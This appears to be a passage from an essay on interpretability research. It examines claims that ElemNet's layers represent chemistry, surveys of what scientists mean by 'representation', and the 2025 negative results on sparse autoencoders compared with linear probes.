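They suggested that later layers represent interactions between elements, and tested this on compounds with equal numbers of two kinds of atom. In the first layer, lithium chloride was closer to magnesium combined with chlorine than to magnesium sulfide. A network with random weights would probably show the same pattern, because the first two share chlorine. If every weight varies independently by the same amount, and one ignores the cut-off at zero, the average squared distance between compounds that share one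 element is half the distance between compounds that share none:

(½)² × 2 = 0.5, compared with (½)² × 4 = 1

In the second layer, compounds like lithium chloride were closest to compounds like magnesium sulfide. Sharing an element can't explain this, because they have none in common. Both kinds are charge-balanced, because lithium's charge of +1 cancels chlorine's −1, and magnesium's +2 cancels sulfur's −2. But the pattern was imperfect in the eighth layer, and Jha and colleagues report neither a randomised-network test nor an intervention to find out whether the predictions depend on the pattern.

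Jha and colleagues wrote that "one possible explanation" for the fading clusters was that each layer learns more complex features, as in image networks. For this belief about image networks, they cited LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's 2015 review and the paper that introduced AlexNet. Duede leaves out the words "one possible explanation" and presents the rest as their reason for thinking that the network had learned chemistry. Jha and colleagues were more careful than that, and they went on to try to test the explanation.

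However, even the original paper is not consistently cautious. Its discussion of the layers ends with the claim that the activations demonstrate the power of deep networks to learn essential domain knowledge. The abstract says that ElemNet "automatically captures" interactions and similarities between elements. In 2022 a review of AI in materials science, *A Survey of Datasets, Preprocessing, Modeling Mechanisms, and Simulation Tools*, repeated the claim that ElemNet can find these by itself. A reader of the review would have no reason to suspect that part of this claim began as a guess based on a different kind of network.

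Some of the original researchers returned to the question in 2024. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *XElemNet*, studied a later version of the network by giving it 3,655 pairs of elements, each in 19 proportions. Chemists can often predict the most stable proportion from the charges. If element A has a charge of +a and element B has a charge of −b, then

share of A = b / (a + b)

For sodium (+1) and oxygen (−2), sodium's share is 2/3, as in sodium oxide. The network's predictions often matched this rule, especially for metals from the first two columns of the periodic table, but failed for some pairs, such as boron and phosphorus. Wang and colleagues concluded that the network could learn how elements interact without being given any chemical theory.

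These results are good evidence about the network's behaviour, but a network can predict the right proportions without a unit or layer that represents charge. Wang and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs to help explain its inner workings, but any other network with the same outputs would have produced the same tree. The researchers left the analysis of activations to future work.

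The checks were probably missing because the network predicted well, the explanation of its layers was plausible, and few people needed to know whether it was true. Opacity had little to do with it. Jha and colleagues had published the trained weights and sample code, so anyone could have removed a layer's charge-balance pattern or repeated the plots on a randomised copy of the network.

### Asking the researchers

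Published papers are a poor guide to what researchers believe, so some studies have asked researchers directly. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) reports a survey experiment that 736 people completed. The analysis covered the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each participant read about brain responses to pictures of things such as faces and houses, then rated six descriptions of those responses on a seven-point scale.

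Neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain "responds to" a face, "processes" it or "carries information" about it. When the word was "represents", their average answer was close to "neither agree nor disagree". The answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps.

Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions to find out what the participants thought a representation requires:

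| What they varied | Effect on willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area | Little or none |
| A response to faces only, or to houses as well | Clear for psychologists, too weak to establish for neuroscientists |
| Whether the area was part of a larger network that used its response | None detected |

In another of the survey's scenarios, a brain area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists were generally unwilling to call this a misrepresentation, although most philosophers think that anything that represents must be able to misrepresent. Yet the overwhelming majority of respondents in all three fields said that cognition involves representations.

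The participants agreed strongly that representations exist but were uncertain about what counts as one, as one would expect if the word's ambiguity helps to protect the belief. Favela and Machery suggest either reforming or eliminating the concept, and stay neutral about which would be better. Richmond (2023), in a commentary under the same title, replies that the study's design doesn't suit this purpose and that the conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. The participants also had only short descriptions, and a careful scientist might choose the middle of the scale for lack of information. This objection is fair, but it doesn't fully explain why telling them that a larger network used the response made no detectable difference.

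The survey also provides no direct evidence about machine learning. Favela and Machery first asked their assistants to collect computer scientists' addresses too, but later told them to leave these out. University servers blocked many of the 14,338 invitations, so the respondents may not be typical even of their own fields.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists, whose work is closer to machine learning. They observed 11 using popular tools that show how much each input matters to a model, and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This supports the worry about persuasive pictures. But the tools explained a model's predictions by its inputs, and the participants were users of such tools rather than researchers making claims about hidden units. Neither study shows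 how many machine learning researchers hold any of the four beliefs.

### Beliefs as working assumptions

More charitably, researchers may treat these beliefs as working assumptions and keep them because they lead to useful experiments. For example, someone who assumes that concepts are directions can train a probe without waiting for a satisfactory theory of representation. In *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, Vilarroya (2017) surveyed neuroscientists about their use of the term "representation" and remarked that the lack of an accepted definition has not hindered research.

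Lipton and Steinhardt take seriously a similar objection to their own standards. The paper that introduced AlexNet combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments took so much computation, and the results were so important, that waiting for the tests might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt answer that most checks take only a few more days of work, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful investigations.

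If a belief is a working assumption, we would expect researchers to drop it when it stops being useful, even if the networks are as opaque as before, but if opacity has entrenched it, we would expect bad results to make little difference.

By 2024 many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which produce dictionaries of directions, would reveal the concepts inside language models, and Google DeepMind had released a large collection of them for public use. Sparse autoencoders then did poorly in several comparisons. Early in 2025 *AxBench*, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, found that simple methods were better both at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes built on sparse autoencoders under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods.

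In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on the autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. The team said it would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it didn't call them useless.

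Opinion shifted in those few months because researchers had found tasks on which the method could perform worse than an alternative that needed fewer resources. Language models had not become noticeably more transparent in that time, which counts against the idea that opacity alone keeps beliefs in place. The shift also shows that a prominent team can publish a negative result about a method it has promoted.

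The comparisons measured whether autoencoders were useful, not whether their directions represent anything. A dictionary could contain real concepts and still perform worse than a probe trained on labelled examples of exactly what researchers wanted to detect. The better-performing method, a linear probe, also uses a direction, so researchers could lose confidence in autoencoders without reconsidering the belief that concepts are directions. Not everyone lost confidence, since other groups were still developing better autoencoders in 2026.

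So the charitable explanation works best for beliefs that people use to build something, because a tool that fails gives them a reason to reconsider. The belief that ElemNet's later layers represent interactions between elements was never tested this way. The network predicts energies equally well whether or not that belief is true, so a chemist who uses only the predictions could be wrong about the layers for years without noticing.
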